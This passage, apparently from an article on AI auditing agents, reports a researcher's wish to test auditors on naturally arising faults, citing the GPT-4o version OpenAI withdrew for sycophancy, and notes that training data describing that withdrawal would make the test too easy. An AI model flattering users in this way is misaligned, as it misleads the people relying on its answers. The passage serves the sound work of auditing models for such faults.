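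Marks shares part of this concern and wants to include faults that arose naturally. For instance, an agent could audit the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, and researchers could compare its findings with the problems users reported. But the test would be too easy for an agent whose training data described the withdrawal.
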